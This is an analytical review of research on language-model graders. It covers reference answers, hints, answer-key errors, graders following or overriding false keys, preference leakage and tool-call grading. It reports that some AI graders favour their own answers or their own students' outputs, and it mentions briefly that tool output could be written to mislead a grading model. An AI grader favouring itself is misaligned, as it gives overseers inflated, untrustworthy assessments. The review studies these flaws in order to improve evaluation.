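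I think the disagreement comes from the difference in tasks. In one of Kumar and colleagues' examples, an assistant told a user that the cost of adding a second floor could not be determined from the passages it had retrieved, but one of them gave a price range per square foot. A grader that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three tries. Even a more skilled grader could not have caught the error, because the price range was in a passage it had not seen. A capable enough grader can find a gap in a proof by reading the proof alone.

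In either case, someone has to supply the material. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) notes that its method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, which olympiads routinely produce but new theorems lack. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that expert-written help is expensive and that model-written help can pass on the model's errors.

### Did the key reduce self-preference?

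Zhou and colleagues also asked whether privileged information makes graders less biased. For Gemini 1.5 Pro's grading errors on Vibe-Eval, they calculated the share that a grader would also have made by always favouring the longer answer, its own answer or the answer with more formatting. One error can fit several biases, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Errors that fit a preference for | Without help | With help |
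|---|---|---|
| The longer answer | 73.3% | 63.6% |
| The grader's own answer | 43.3% | 45.5% |
| More formatting | 20.0% | 9.1% |

The paper concludes that privileged information reduces the first and third biases but has limited impact on self-preference. The figures don't support a conclusion that strong, because they are shares of the errors, and the number of errors also changed. If a grader makes fewer errors and the share favouring itself stays the same, it wrongly favours itself less often.

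Neither version of the paper gives the error counts, but they can be partly inferred from the rounded percentages. With at most 269 pairs, the total number of errors must be a multiple of 30 in the first column and of 11 in the second. The smallest counts that fit are 13 self-favouring errors out of 30 before and 5 out of 11 after, a fall of more than half, but the true counts may be larger. A grader whose correlation with the human ratings is only 0.275 should make more than 30 errors in 269 pairs, so either the table covers only a sample or the totals are something like 90 and 33. Unless the total number of errors hardly changed, the number of self-favouring errors fell.

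If the smallest counts are right, they are too small to support firm conclusions. Five out of 11 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 20% to 70%. Formatting errors would have fallen from 6 out of 30 (20%) to 1 out of 11 (9.1%), but one more error would have made the second figure 18.2%, almost the same as the first.

It's also unclear whether 43.3% indicates self-preference. Every pair contained one answer by Gemini 1.5 Pro and one by GPT-4 Turbo, so any error that wasn't a false tie favoured one or the other. A grader that picked at random would often wrongly favour its own answer. How often depends on how many pairs GPT-4 Turbo should have won, which the paper doesn't report. Separating self-preference from ordinary error requires a control like the one Roytburg and colleagues used.

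The improvements on length and formatting may have another cause. The grading prompt with the reference answer also states that responses need not be "well-formatted, detailed or informative", and its guideline recommends being concise when correct. Such instructions could reduce a grader's preference for long, heavily formatted answers even without a reference answer. The prompt has no similar instruction about the grader's own answers.

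Ma and colleagues' proofs provide a second test of whether graders favour their own work, and the results are again mixed. All the graders had the reference solution and the marking scheme. Gemini 2.5 Pro overscored its own proofs by 1.42 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45, but underscored o3's by 0.09. DeepSeek-R1 overscored its own proofs by 0.99 and Gemini's by nearly as much, 0.96, while o3 underscored its own by 0.37. So a grader can score its own work much too high even when it has the reference solution, but this isn't a general rule.

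### When the candidates get hints

Candidates can also receive privileged information. Zhou and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet break each worked solution into three hints that build on one another without giving away the final answer. Candidates then attempted each problem with no hints, one, two or all three, which gave each problem four levels of difficulty.

For example, one problem asks for the factors of −16x⁴ + x² + 2x + 1. The first hint is only to look for a clever way to rewrite the expression. The second is that its first and last terms suggest a difference of squares. The third gives the rewritten form, (x + 1)² − (4x²)², which leaves the candidate only one textbook step.

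The researchers tested hints on problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH that Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro each solved less than 10% of the time. With three hints, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 80%. The two models were easiest to tell apart with one or two hints, and hard to tell apart when both failed or solved nearly all the problems. This is a good reason to use hints when a benchmark is too hard for every model being compared.

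But the hints also change what the benchmark measures, because a model that can finish someone else's solution isn't necessarily good at starting its own. On the olympiad problems, GPT-4o's win rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 40.2% without hints to 26.6% with three. GPT-4-1106, an older version of GPT-4, fell from 51.0% to 37.5%, and from second place to seventh among eight candidates. Claude 3 Opus, an earlier Anthropic model, rose from 42.9% to 48.0%. A win rate on 148 problems is uncertain by up to about 8 points either way, so the two GPT declines are probably real, but the smaller changes may be noise.

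Zhou and colleagues interpret this to mean that GPT-4o excels at hard problems and the Gemini models make better use of help. I'm not convinced by the claim about GPT-4o, which scored only 40.2% on the original problems without hints, seventh among the eight candidates. The MATH results can't support the claim either, because the researchers selected problems that the Gemini models had failed, which gives any other model an advantage.

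The second half has better support. On the MATH problems, the researchers checked final answers against known ones, so no model had to judge them. Flash scored more than 30 points higher than GPT-4o when both had all the hints. Grader bias can't explain that gap, but the hints might, since they all came from one model.

### One model in three roles

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the hints, graded the attempts and was the opponent in every olympiad match. The researchers chose it as grader because its grades agreed best with the experts' grades. Still, it could influence the results, because its hints might suit its own way of reasoning and it might grade its own attempts more generously.

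To test for the first problem, the researchers repeated the MATH experiment with hints written by Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Whichever model wrote the hints, accuracy rose with the number of hints, and Pro stayed ahead of Flash. The outcome was the same when they varied the number of hints from two to four. This is reassuring about Flash and Pro, but they come from the same family, and neither Claude nor any GPT model was a candidate in the check. It therefore doesn't show whether GPT-4o would have gained more from its own hints.

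The second problem had no comparable check, and the correlation of 0.71 doesn't serve as one. Claude's own attempt was in all 136 pairs that the experts judged. Suppose verdicts run from −2, a clear win for Claude, to 2, a clear win for its rival, and the experts give four pairs −1, 0, 1 and 2. A biased Claude that moved each verdict one step in its own favour would give −2, −1, 0 and 1. The Spearman correlation would be a perfect 1 because the order is unchanged, but the rival's two-to-one win would have become a two-to-one win for Claude.

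The results show no blatant favouritism, since Claude as grader put Gemini 1.5 Pro slightly ahead of itself, at 51.7% over all hint levels. A milder bias would be easy to miss, but the researchers already had the data to look for one, because experts and five graders had judged the same 136 pairs. If Claude's win rate was higher in its own verdicts than in the experts', and the other four graders showed no such difference, that would suggest self-preference.

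## Who wrote the answer key: human and model-written references compared

Expert-written keys are slow and expensive to produce, so benchmark builders are tempted to have a model write them. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick and colleagues (2025) measured how much this harms grading. Their graders scored the same answers with no key, with a key the grader had written, and with a key written by a person.

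### Five graders and three kinds of key

The questions came from MT-Bench, whose faulty reference answers the researchers had corrected by hand, and from BFF-Bench, a new set of 160 business and finance questions with expert-written references. Human annotators marked 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect. Each of the five graders also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate those it got right from those it got wrong.

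Each pair in the pairwise test contained one right and one wrong answer, and the grader had to pick the more correct one. It judged each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The figures below are Cohen's kappa, where 0 means the grader agreed with the annotators no more than chance would predict and 1 means complete agreement.

| Grader | Answered correctly: no key | Own key | Human key | Answered incorrectly: no key | Own key | Human key |
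|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Over all questions, GPT-4o's agreement with the annotators was 0.47 with no key, 0.64 with its own key and 0.85 with the human one. Its own key cost almost nothing to produce and gave nearly half the gain of the human key, but the table shows that this gain came entirely from questions GPT-4o could already answer. On the questions it could not answer, its own key halved its agreement with the annotators, while the human key nearly tripled it.

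The halving could be noise, because the 95% intervals are about 0.15 either way. All five graders got worse with their own keys on the questions they had got wrong, but they judged many of the same answers, so their results aren't independent. The gap between the self-written and human keys is much too large to be noise.

In one exception, when Qwen 2.5 7B graded answers one at a time, its own key raised its agreement from 0.13 to 0.29 on questions it had got wrong. This is probably because a wrong key makes a grader fail nearly everything, and most answers to hard questions are wrong. In the pairwise test, one answer is always right, so being strict with every answer doesn't help.

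The comparison also somewhat favours the human-written key. The annotators were told to grade by that key despite any errors they noticed, so a grader given the same key is more likely to agree with them, even where the key is wrong.

To test whether human authorship itself matters, Krumdick and colleagues took the questions GPT-4o had answered correctly and used its human-checked answers as the key. Agreement was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for the human key, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. They conclude that what matters is whether the key is correct. That is plausible, although the intervals leave room for a real difference. The finding also has limited practical use, because keys help most on the questions GPT-4o gets wrong, and those keys have to come from another source.

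### How a blind spot turns into evidence

Suppose a grader's own answer for the capital of Australia is Sydney, and a candidate answers that it is Canberra, which the founders chose as a compromise between Sydney and Melbourne. Without a key, the grader might accept this explanation. But if the grader's own answer is supplied as the reference, the prompt in *No Free Labels* states that the reference is always correct. Following that prompt means treating the grader's guess as fact and the candidate's explanation as a detailed argument for a wrong answer.

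Writing the key first, which protects a grader from bad arguments, also keeps good ones from correcting it.

A self-written key also makes it harder to measure self-preference. Krumdick and colleagues found that graders wrongly passed their own answers more often than other models' answers with every kind of key. The gap was largest with no key or a self-written one and smaller with a human one. But when a grader marks its own wrong answer against its own key, it is comparing the answer with itself or a close copy, so the answer would pass even without favouritism. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports a harmless version of this effect, in which a grader with the reference rarely failed correct answers, partly because they repeated the reference.

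### The case for self-written keys

*Do Before You Judge* makes a better case for the method than these results suggest. It tested 11 graders on 21 tasks with answers from three relatively weak models. The ordinary prompt already told the grader to solve the problem before comparing. Even so, on MMLU-Pro the share of answers graders passed was 11 to 22 percentage points higher than the share that was right.

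Writing the key beforehand greatly reduced this leniency. On MMLU-Pro questions that the grader could answer but the candidate got wrong, F1 (an accuracy score from 0 to 1) rose from a range of 0.46–0.75 to 0.78–0.97. So a grader that can answer a question often fails to use that ability once it sees a plausible wrong answer.

The paper's main result is harder to interpret. The study measured the correlation between a grader answering a question correctly and correctly judging another model's answer to it, controlling for whether that answer was correct. Self-written keys raised this correlation by about 0.35 on average. But the correlation rises if a grader judges better on questions it can answer or worse on questions it can't, and both happened. A grader with a reliable human key would show little correlation, since it could judge well whether or not it could answer the question itself.

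The two papers therefore agree on what a self-written key does. Whether it helps overall depends on how many of the questions the grader can answer, and the table allows a rough estimate of the break-even point. GPT-4o's own key raised its agreement by 0.27 on questions it had answered correctly and lowered it by 0.14 on the rest, so the key helps overall if GPT-4o can answer more than about 34% of the questions (0.14 / (0.27 + 0.14)). The same calculation gives 15 to 28% for the other four graders. It averages kappa values, which is only approximately valid.

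*Do Before You Judge* found that answer keys written by the grader itself beat the ordinary prompt on MMLU-Pro once the grader's own accuracy exceeded 50%, and it warns that this threshold will vary between datasets. Its higher figure is consistent with the lower one, since it used a stronger ordinary prompt and scored graders differently.

A grader that can answer 80% of a benchmark is well above the break-even point and will grade better overall with its own key, but its mistakes will be concentrated in the other 20%. Those are often the questions that separate the strongest candidates. *Do Before You Judge* recommends the method when good keys are too expensive to obtain, which seems reasonable for comparing weak models but risky for comparing models as good as the grader.

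Grading with no key at all also causes errors. In *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, Kranti and Vajjala (2026) found across three languages that graders without a key tended to give wrong answers too much credit. Adding a reference answer flipped as many as 85% of the correct-or-incorrect verdicts in some settings. Where they had human annotations for comparison, the changes generally brought the verdicts closer to the human judgement. They recommend grading a sample with reference answers before trusting a grader to work without them.

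A correct key doesn't guarantee accurate grades either. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) had two small Qwen3 models grade 4,530 answers about solar-cell materials, with keys that a program had computed. The 8-billion-parameter grader still passed 17.0% of the wrong answers and failed 7.3% of the right ones. It marked 32.5% of the answers correct, but its error rates imply that only about 20% were. Because most of the answers were wrong, a moderate false-pass rate inflated the score by more than half.

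### Keys from another model, and preference leakage

A stronger model, rather than the grader itself, can write the answer key. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, references helped the weaker grader more, raising Llama-3-8B's accuracy by about 17 points and Qwen-2.5-72B's by 5.2 points, from 79.4% to 84.6%. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes, but its keys might favour candidates that resemble it.

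The reason to suspect this is a related effect called preference leakage, in which a grader favours models trained on its own output or on a related model's. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained three copies of a small model, Mistral 7B, each on one set of answers, and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. The three large models then graded these "students" against one another on two sets of open-ended prompts.

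Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 60% win rate against Gemini's student, and Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's figure is 20% above average. Gemini gives its own student 60%, which is also 20% above that student's average. The preference leakage score is the mean of these two percentages, so it is 20%.

For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6% with Mistral students and 27.9% with Qwen students. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%, but for GPT-4o and Llama it was only −0.1% and 1.7%. Li and colleagues conclude that leakage is widespread, but both affected pairs include Gemini, and the score doesn't identify which grader in a pair is biased. If Gemini gave its own student a 70% win rate and GPT-4o, with no bias, gave each student 50%, the score would still be about 21%. The results could therefore come from a single biased grader or from a general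 tendency.

The effect was smaller when the grader was a relative of the model that wrote the training data rather than that model itself. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the data, the leakage score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% with close relatives as graders, and to 2.8% with older models from the same developers. Style seems to explain part of the effect, even though the graders were poor at recognising their students' answers. In a later test, having another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style cut the GPT-4o and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics.

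Applying any of this to answer keys is an inference, because Li and colleagues varied who wrote the training data, not who wrote the key. No published study seems to compare keys from different model families while keeping the grader the same. Researchers could do this fairly simply by collecting correct keys from three families, having one grader use each set in turn, and checking whether candidates score higher when a model from their own family wrote the key.

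If all the keys are correct, the effect should be close to zero for short answers, because a date, for example, looks the same whoever wrote it. It could be larger for essays or explanations, where a candidate trained on the key-writer's output may share its wording and choice of points. Errors in a model-written key are a separate danger, because related models will probably make the same errors more often than other candidates, which would favour them even if the grader ignored style.

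### When people get the key wrong

Human-written keys contain errors too, and the way builders select hard questions can make them surprisingly common. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes an audit by FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature. It used one of these agents and outside experts to check the benchmark's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. Published research directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The remaining 20% depended on interpretation.

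Humanity's Last Exam accepted only questions that leading models got wrong. A model can be marked wrong because the question is hard or because the answer key is wrong. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the models correctly answer 90% of the sound ones. Only 95 sound questions pass this filter, along with nearly all of the 50 bad ones, so the error rate rises from 5% to about 34%. Human review was supposed to catch such errors, but according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check its accuracy fully.

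FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set of questions. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the benchmark, later did its own check and estimated the error rate for this subject area at 18%, or 25% under a definition closer to FutureHouse's. The disagreement is partly about what counts as an error, but even at the lower rate, a candidate that answered every question correctly could score at most about 82%. Physics appears to have a similar problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from the same benchmark and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible.

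Overall accuracy for eight leading models was 7 to 10 points higher on the version repaired by Zhai and colleagues. Experts made the final decisions, but Zhai and colleagues also had several models attempt each question eight times and looked for extreme disagreement with the key. This helps find wrong answers in the key when the models are right, but it is much less likely to expose errors that the models share, which the key then rewards.

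One question in *No Free Labels* asks for the difference between an annuity, a financial product that pays a steady income, and an individual retirement account (IRA), a tax-advantaged way to save. To test the effect of errors in the key, the researchers wrote a false one that swaps the two, describing the annuity as an investment account and the IRA as an insurance product. Graders don't always follow the key, but if one follows this key, a candidate that explains both terms correctly fails and one that makes the same swap passes. The first candidate loses a point and the second gains one it didn't earn, which shifts the gap between them by two points.

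Such false keys were worse than no key. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the annotators was 0.46 without a key and 0.21 with a false one. A key from an unrelated question gave 0.50, so the harm came from the false content rather than extra text in the prompt.

Some keys are incomplete rather than wrong. One physics question requires Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of load cycles it survives. The key is based on 10 million cycles, but one million is an equally standard choice. If the exponent is −0.1, a typical value for metals, the two choices give stresses that differ by about 26%, too much for a grader to dismiss as rounding. A candidate that chose one million would fail despite sound reasoning. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* looked at 26 answers that were labelled wrong by comparison with references but that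 human annotators judged factually correct. Graders that had only the references gave them average scores of about 0.3, while graders that had retrieved relevant facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

Checking keys by hand is expensive, so researchers have begun to use models for this too. In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the keys of 612 medical questions, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every objection. They rejected 125 keys as wrong, outdated, ambiguous or no better than an alternative. Most of the 612 were questions that models had disagreed on or all failed, so that 20% isn't the benchmark's error rate. Removing the 125 questions raised every candidate's accuracy by two to three points and barely changed the ranking.

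The audit also looked at 94 questions that all twelve candidates had failed and on which at least eight had given the same answer. The objection to the key stood in 59 of these cases, and in 45 the second reviewer's own answer matched the candidates' shared answer. The simplest interpretation is that the candidates were right and the human-written key was wrong, but the second reviewer is also a model and may have made the same mistake as the candidates. Only someone with independent medical knowledge can tell which explanation is correct.

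## When the answer key contradicts the grader's own belief

A grader that disagrees with the answer key might overrule it, whether the mistake is in the key or in the grader's own belief. Two experiments from 2026 tested this by replacing correct keys with wrong ones, with seemingly opposite results. Lee and colleagues found that graders often disregarded a wrong key, while Ma, Wang and colleagues, in *Judges Follow the Reference*, found that graders often followed it.

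In both experiments, a false key made graders reject many right answers. The results differ mainly for wrong answers that match the false key. On science questions, ten of the 13 graders in the first experiment marked most of these answers wrong, while the graders in the second often accepted them.

### Four pairings of key and answer

One of Lee and colleagues' questions asks who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The true key is Gianluigi Buffon. For a "random swap", the researchers replaced it with an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset, in this case Joyce John II, who is not a footballer at all. They also had GPT-4o write one answer that named Buffon and one that named Joyce John II. Two keys and two answers give four pairings:

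| Key | Candidate's answer | Verdict that follows the key |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon | Buffon | Correct |
| Buffon | Joyce John II | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Buffon | Incorrect |
| Joyce John II | Joyce John II | Correct |

Graders are scored only on agreement with the key, so a grader that passes Buffon in the third row makes an error. Accuracy with the true key is the average over the first two rows, and accuracy with the false key is the average over the last two. The accuracy gap is the true-key accuracy minus the false-key accuracy. For example, a grader that is right 98% and 96% of the time in the first two rows, and 90% and 20% of the time in the last two, has a gap of 97 − 55 = 42 points.

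The researchers did this with four sets of factual questions and kept only false keys that all 13 graders identified as wrong. The grading prompt, taken from SimpleQA, defines an answer as correct if it contains the key's information and doesn't contradict the key. The prompt includes no warning that the key may conflict with the grader's own knowledge.

### What the graders did with a false key

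The effect was largest on SciQ, a set of science questions. The first four rows below give the percentage of verdicts that followed the key, and the last two give the overall accuracies.

| SciQ, random swap | GPT-4o | Qwen-3-30B | Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True key, true answer | 96.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| True key, false answer | 97.6 | 97.4 | 98.6 | 95.2 |
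| False key, true answer | 85.5 | 83.9 | 74.6 | 91.8 |
| False key, matching false answer | 14.0 | 14.7 | 94.4 | 98.8 |
| Accuracy with the true key | 98.5 | 98.6 | 99.0 | 97.6 |
| Accuracy with the false key | 49.8 | 49.3 | 85.2 | 95.3 |

(The paper's breakdown doesn't always average to its overall figures. The largest mismatch is for GPT-4o with the true key, where the rows give 97.0% instead of 98.5%.)

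GPT-4o's 49.8% accuracy came from failing most answers, not from guessing at random. With the false key, it failed 85.5% of the true answers and 86.0% of the false ones that matched the key. A grader that used only its own knowledge would have passed the true answers and failed the false ones, for an accuracy of 0% against the key. GPT-4o instead behaved as if an answer had to agree with both the key and its own knowledge. Lee and colleagues blame over-reliance on the grader's own knowledge. That explains why GPT-4o failed the false answers, but it also used the false key to reject answers it should have known were true.

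Their explanation fits Qwen-2.5-72B better. It passed 77% of the true answers even though they contradicted the false answer key, and it failed 53% of the false answers that matched the key.

The reasoning version of the small model Qwen-3-4B made the opposite mistake to GPT-4o. When the key was false, it passed 93% of the false answers that matched the key but also 76% of the true answers, as if agreement with either the key or its own knowledge were enough. Without reasoning, Qwen-3-4B passed only 18% of the matching answers and 9% of the true ones. Accuracy with the false key was similar, at 59.4% with reasoning and 54.7% without, even though the reasoning version passed far more answers of both kinds.

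### Does a more capable grader follow the key?

Lee and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that making a grader larger doesn't help if it doesn't reason, which is narrower than their conclusion that the problem persists as graders become more capable. With false keys on SciQ, accuracy fell from 57.2% for Qwen-2.5-7B to 45.7% for the 32-billion-parameter version and 35.1% for the 72-billion one. Larger models know more science, so the false keys probably contradicted more of what they knew.

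The reasoning models don't fit the broader claim. Qwen-3-30B had a gap of 49.3 points, but its reasoning version had a gap of only 13.8. Size also helped, since the 4-billion-parameter reasoning version had a gap of 39.1. GPT-5's gap was 2.3 points on SciQ and at most 2.8 on any of the four datasets with random swaps. GPT-5 was the newest of the 13 graders and is now more than a year old, so this failure may be uncommon in the strongest current models, although the experiment can't show that.

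Asking an ordinary model to write out its reasoning does not reliably narrow the gap. It raised GPT-4o's gap on SciQ from 48.7 to 66.2 points, but lowered the gap on PopQA, a set of questions about people and other entities, from 27.1 to 15.7. The researchers read 100 cases in which written reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them GPT-4o explicitly overrode the key. In one case, both the false key and the answer being graded named Bing Russell as Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*. GPT-4o wrote that the key was incorrect and that the answer should have been Shere Khan.

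A more direct instruction to use only the key, with a warning that it might differ from the grader's own knowledge, reduced GPT-4o's gap on SciQ somewhat, to 34.1 points. A majority vote over five verdicts left the gap almost unchanged at 47.2 points.

These gaps probably overstate the problem for real benchmarks, where wrong keys are usually believable, so Lee and colleagues also had GPT-5 write plausible false keys. For the goalkeeping award, it suggested Jens Lehmann, another goalkeeper. On SciQ, GPT-4o passed 60.5% of the false answers that matched plausible keys, compared with 14.0% for random keys, and its gap fell to 22.0 points. For Qwen-3-30B, the gap was 19.1 points without reasoning and 3.5 with it.

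The strength of the grader's belief seems to matter too. Gaps were larger when the false key was a famous person than when it was an obscure one, and smaller on questions whose answers change quickly. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a related effect in graders that rate persuasion. In 88% of the failures they identified, the grader's beliefs had inflated the rating.

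### When the key is right and the grader is wrong

Testing for a shared blind spot requires the reverse setup, in which the key is right and the candidate repeats the grader's own mistake. One part of Lee and colleagues' experiment comes close to this. They first asked each grader the questions without a key, and where its answer differed from the true key, they used that answer as the false key. On 1,000 questions from NQ-Open, a set of search queries, this gave 327 cases for GPT-4o and 351 for GPT-5.

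The accuracy gap was now close to zero. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that graders mark reliably when the key agrees with their beliefs. But in these cases the true key contradicts the grader. If graders had stuck to their wrong beliefs as firmly as GPT-4o stuck to its scientific knowledge, they would have been much less accurate with the true key than with their own answer as the key, making the gap strongly negative. The result therefore suggests a more encouraging conclusion than the paper's: graders give up a wrong belief fairly readily when they see the right answer, perhaps because they are less sure of the things they get wrong.

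However, a gap of zero doesn't mean accuracy was high. One question asks for a word that means separation of church and state. The key is "separationism", and GPT-4o answered "secularism". Suppose a grader accepts both words, whichever one is the key. It is right whenever the answer matches the key and wrong whenever it doesn't, so its accuracy is 50% with either key and the gap is zero. It would also pass "secularism", its own supposed mistake, every time, even when given the true key.

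To settle this, we would need to know how often a grader passes its own mistakes when it has the true key, but the paper doesn't report that rate, even in the appendix. The nearest figures are for plausible wrong answers that the graders had recognised as wrong. With the true key on SciQ, GPT-4o passed 1.0% of these, GPT-5 1.1%, Llama-3.3-70B 16.0% and Qwen-2.5-72B 30.6%. A mistake that the grader shares should be at least as hard to catch, so these rates are probably lower bounds for shared mistakes of the same kind.

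In *No Free Labels*, GPT-4o was given human-written answer keys and agreed with the annotators almost as well on questions it had answered incorrectly as on the rest. This is only partly reassuring, because the wrong answers it graded weren't necessarily ones it would have given.

Some of these "mistakes" may not be mistakes. GPT-5 is a much stronger model than GPT-4o, yet it disagreed with the NQ-Open keys slightly more often. Many of the disagreements could come from debatable keys like "separationism", outdated keys or differences in wording. People would need to remove those cases first for the measurement to be useful.

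### Tool calls with a wrong reference

Ma, Wang and colleagues studied graders that check tool calls, the instructions an AI agent sends to other software. If a user asks for an alarm at 5 in the afternoon, for example, the agent should call an alarm function with the time set to 17:00, but one model sent 15:00.

The grader receives the request, a description of the function and the proposed value, and returns a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the value is to be right. It can also receive a reference, which here gave the correct value as 17:00 and quoted the user's words as the source. For the swap test, the researchers changed only the time in the reference, to 15:00, and kept the quotation as it was.

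Qwen3.8-27B, the largest of the four graders in this test, gave these scores:

| Reference | Score for 17:00 (right) | Score for 15:00 (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| States 17:00 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| States 15:00 | 0.00 | 0.99 |

Without a reference, the grader preferred the same wrong time as the model that made the call, a small example of a shared blind spot. The grader dropped this preference when given the correct reference, but returned to it with slightly more confidence when given the wrong one.

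The example is more dramatic than the typical case, because the researchers drew it from the only 14 of 749 values for which all four graders reversed both verdicts. To summarise all the scores, they used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right value gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. If two right values score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the right value scores higher in three of the four possible comparisons, so the AUROC is 75 out of 100. Random scoring gives 50, and a grader that always scores wrong values above right ones gets 0.

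On two benchmarks whose wrong values came from real models, the graders' AUROC ranged from 92 to nearly 100 with correct references and from 43 to 78 with swapped ones. With the swap, graders accepted right values (scored them at least 0.5) less often, by 15 to 57 percentage points, and wrong values more often, by 20 to 58 points. The swap also changed many verdicts that the graders had got right with no reference, so the reference affected more than the cases in which they had no opinion.

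The swap misled the graders less on a third benchmark, FinTrace, which covers financial queries. The researchers made its wrong values by rule, for example by shifting a year or replacing a company's stock symbol with another. Acceptance of these values rose by at most 20 points after the swap, and AUROC stayed between 80 and nearly 100. But acceptance of right values still fell by 26 to 73 points for three of the four graders.

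### The derivation gap

These graders depend on a reference partly because they often see less than the candidate did, whereas in the earlier sections the grader had information that the candidate lacked. An agent may have read thousands of characters of search results, while the grader gets a shortened version to save space.

In one case, a user wanted to rent a car at Perth Airport, and the agent looked up a vehicle by an ID from an earlier search. The search result was 8,560 characters long, but the graders' copy stopped after 1,000, and the ID first appeared at character 2,946. All four graders rejected the correct ID.

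Ma, Wang and colleagues call the resulting drop in acceptance the derivation gap:

derivation gap = acceptance rate of correct values visible in the grader's input − acceptance rate of correct values that aren't

Some graders give much higher scores than others, so the researchers set each grader's threshold to accept 80% of all correct values on a benchmark. For values like the vehicle ID, which appeared only in the part that was cut or dropped, the gap ranged from 56 to 81 points across seven graders.

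Missing text can't be the whole cause. Some correct values are defaults, which a function uses if the user doesn't mention a setting. On one benchmark, graders received the complete function description, including the default, but still accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 points less often than values that appeared in the request. Repeating the default in an extra line changed acceptance by at most 6 points. A reference that explained why the default applied helped much more.

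In a further test, the researchers moved the correct value into a list of eight entries from an earlier tool call, where the other seven held values from other requests. When the graders could see the correct entry, AUROC was 92 to nearly 100. When the text they saw was cut off just before that entry, leaving a wrong one visible, AUROC dropped to between 40 and 49. The graders tended to prefer the wrong value they could see, whereas a cautious grader would have been unsure about both.

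### A reference from a model that hasn't seen the answer

The remedy in the same paper, DeRef, adds a model that reads the full history and writes a reference stating what each value should be and where it comes from. This model never sees the candidate's value. The grader then reads the reference along with its usual shortened input. In the test with the hidden entry, this raised AUROC to between 98 and nearly 100. On the three ordinary benchmarks, it improved results for all 12 combinations of grader and benchmark, by 1.4 to 22.1 points.

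The method resembles the self-written keys of Zheng and colleagues, except that the writer of the reference has more information than the grader. The writer and grader can be the same model. Qwen3.8-27B wrote all the references, and when it was also the grader, they raised its AUROC on ComplexFuncBench, a benchmark of multi-step tasks, from 78.9 to 95.1. The AUROC was only 85.5 when the writer saw the shortened history, and 88.2 when it saw everything but had its reasoning turned off. So the gain came largely from the extra information and reasoning, neither of which would help with a mistake that Qwen3.8-27B makes even after reading everything carefully.

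Hiding the candidate's value from the writer has a drawback as well as a benefit. On ComplexFuncBench, a writer that saw the value gave it as the expected value in 6.6% of the cases where it was wrong, compared with 1.1% for a writer that didn't see it. Yet the graders' average AUROC there was 2.7 points higher when the writer had seen the value. On the other two benchmarks it was 2.6 and 0.8 points lower. Seeing the value can lead a writer to copy the candidate's mistakes, but it can also help the writer find where the value came from.

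The swap test also shows that one error in the reference can mislead every grader that uses it, which is the method's main weakness. Ma, Wang and colleagues warn that a tool's output could even be written to mislead the model that reads it, and they recommend that a person review any high-stakes judgment.

### Wrong answers that resemble a correct key

Even a correct answer key can mislead a grader if a bad answer resembles the key. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used 1,056 pairs of answers, one better and one worse, from 12 kinds of task. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the worse answer in each pair to resemble a reference answer without changing its meaning. Six graders then scored the answers with and without the reference.

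The reference improved every grader's accuracy on the original pairs, by 0.6 to 4.7 points, but lowered it on the rewritten pairs, by 0.2 to 4.5 points. Most of the loss of accuracy on the rewritten pairs didn't depend on the reference. Rewriting the worse answers reduced accuracy by 6 to 11 points even for graders that never saw the reference. The rewriting may have made some of those answers better, in which case preferring them was not a mistake.

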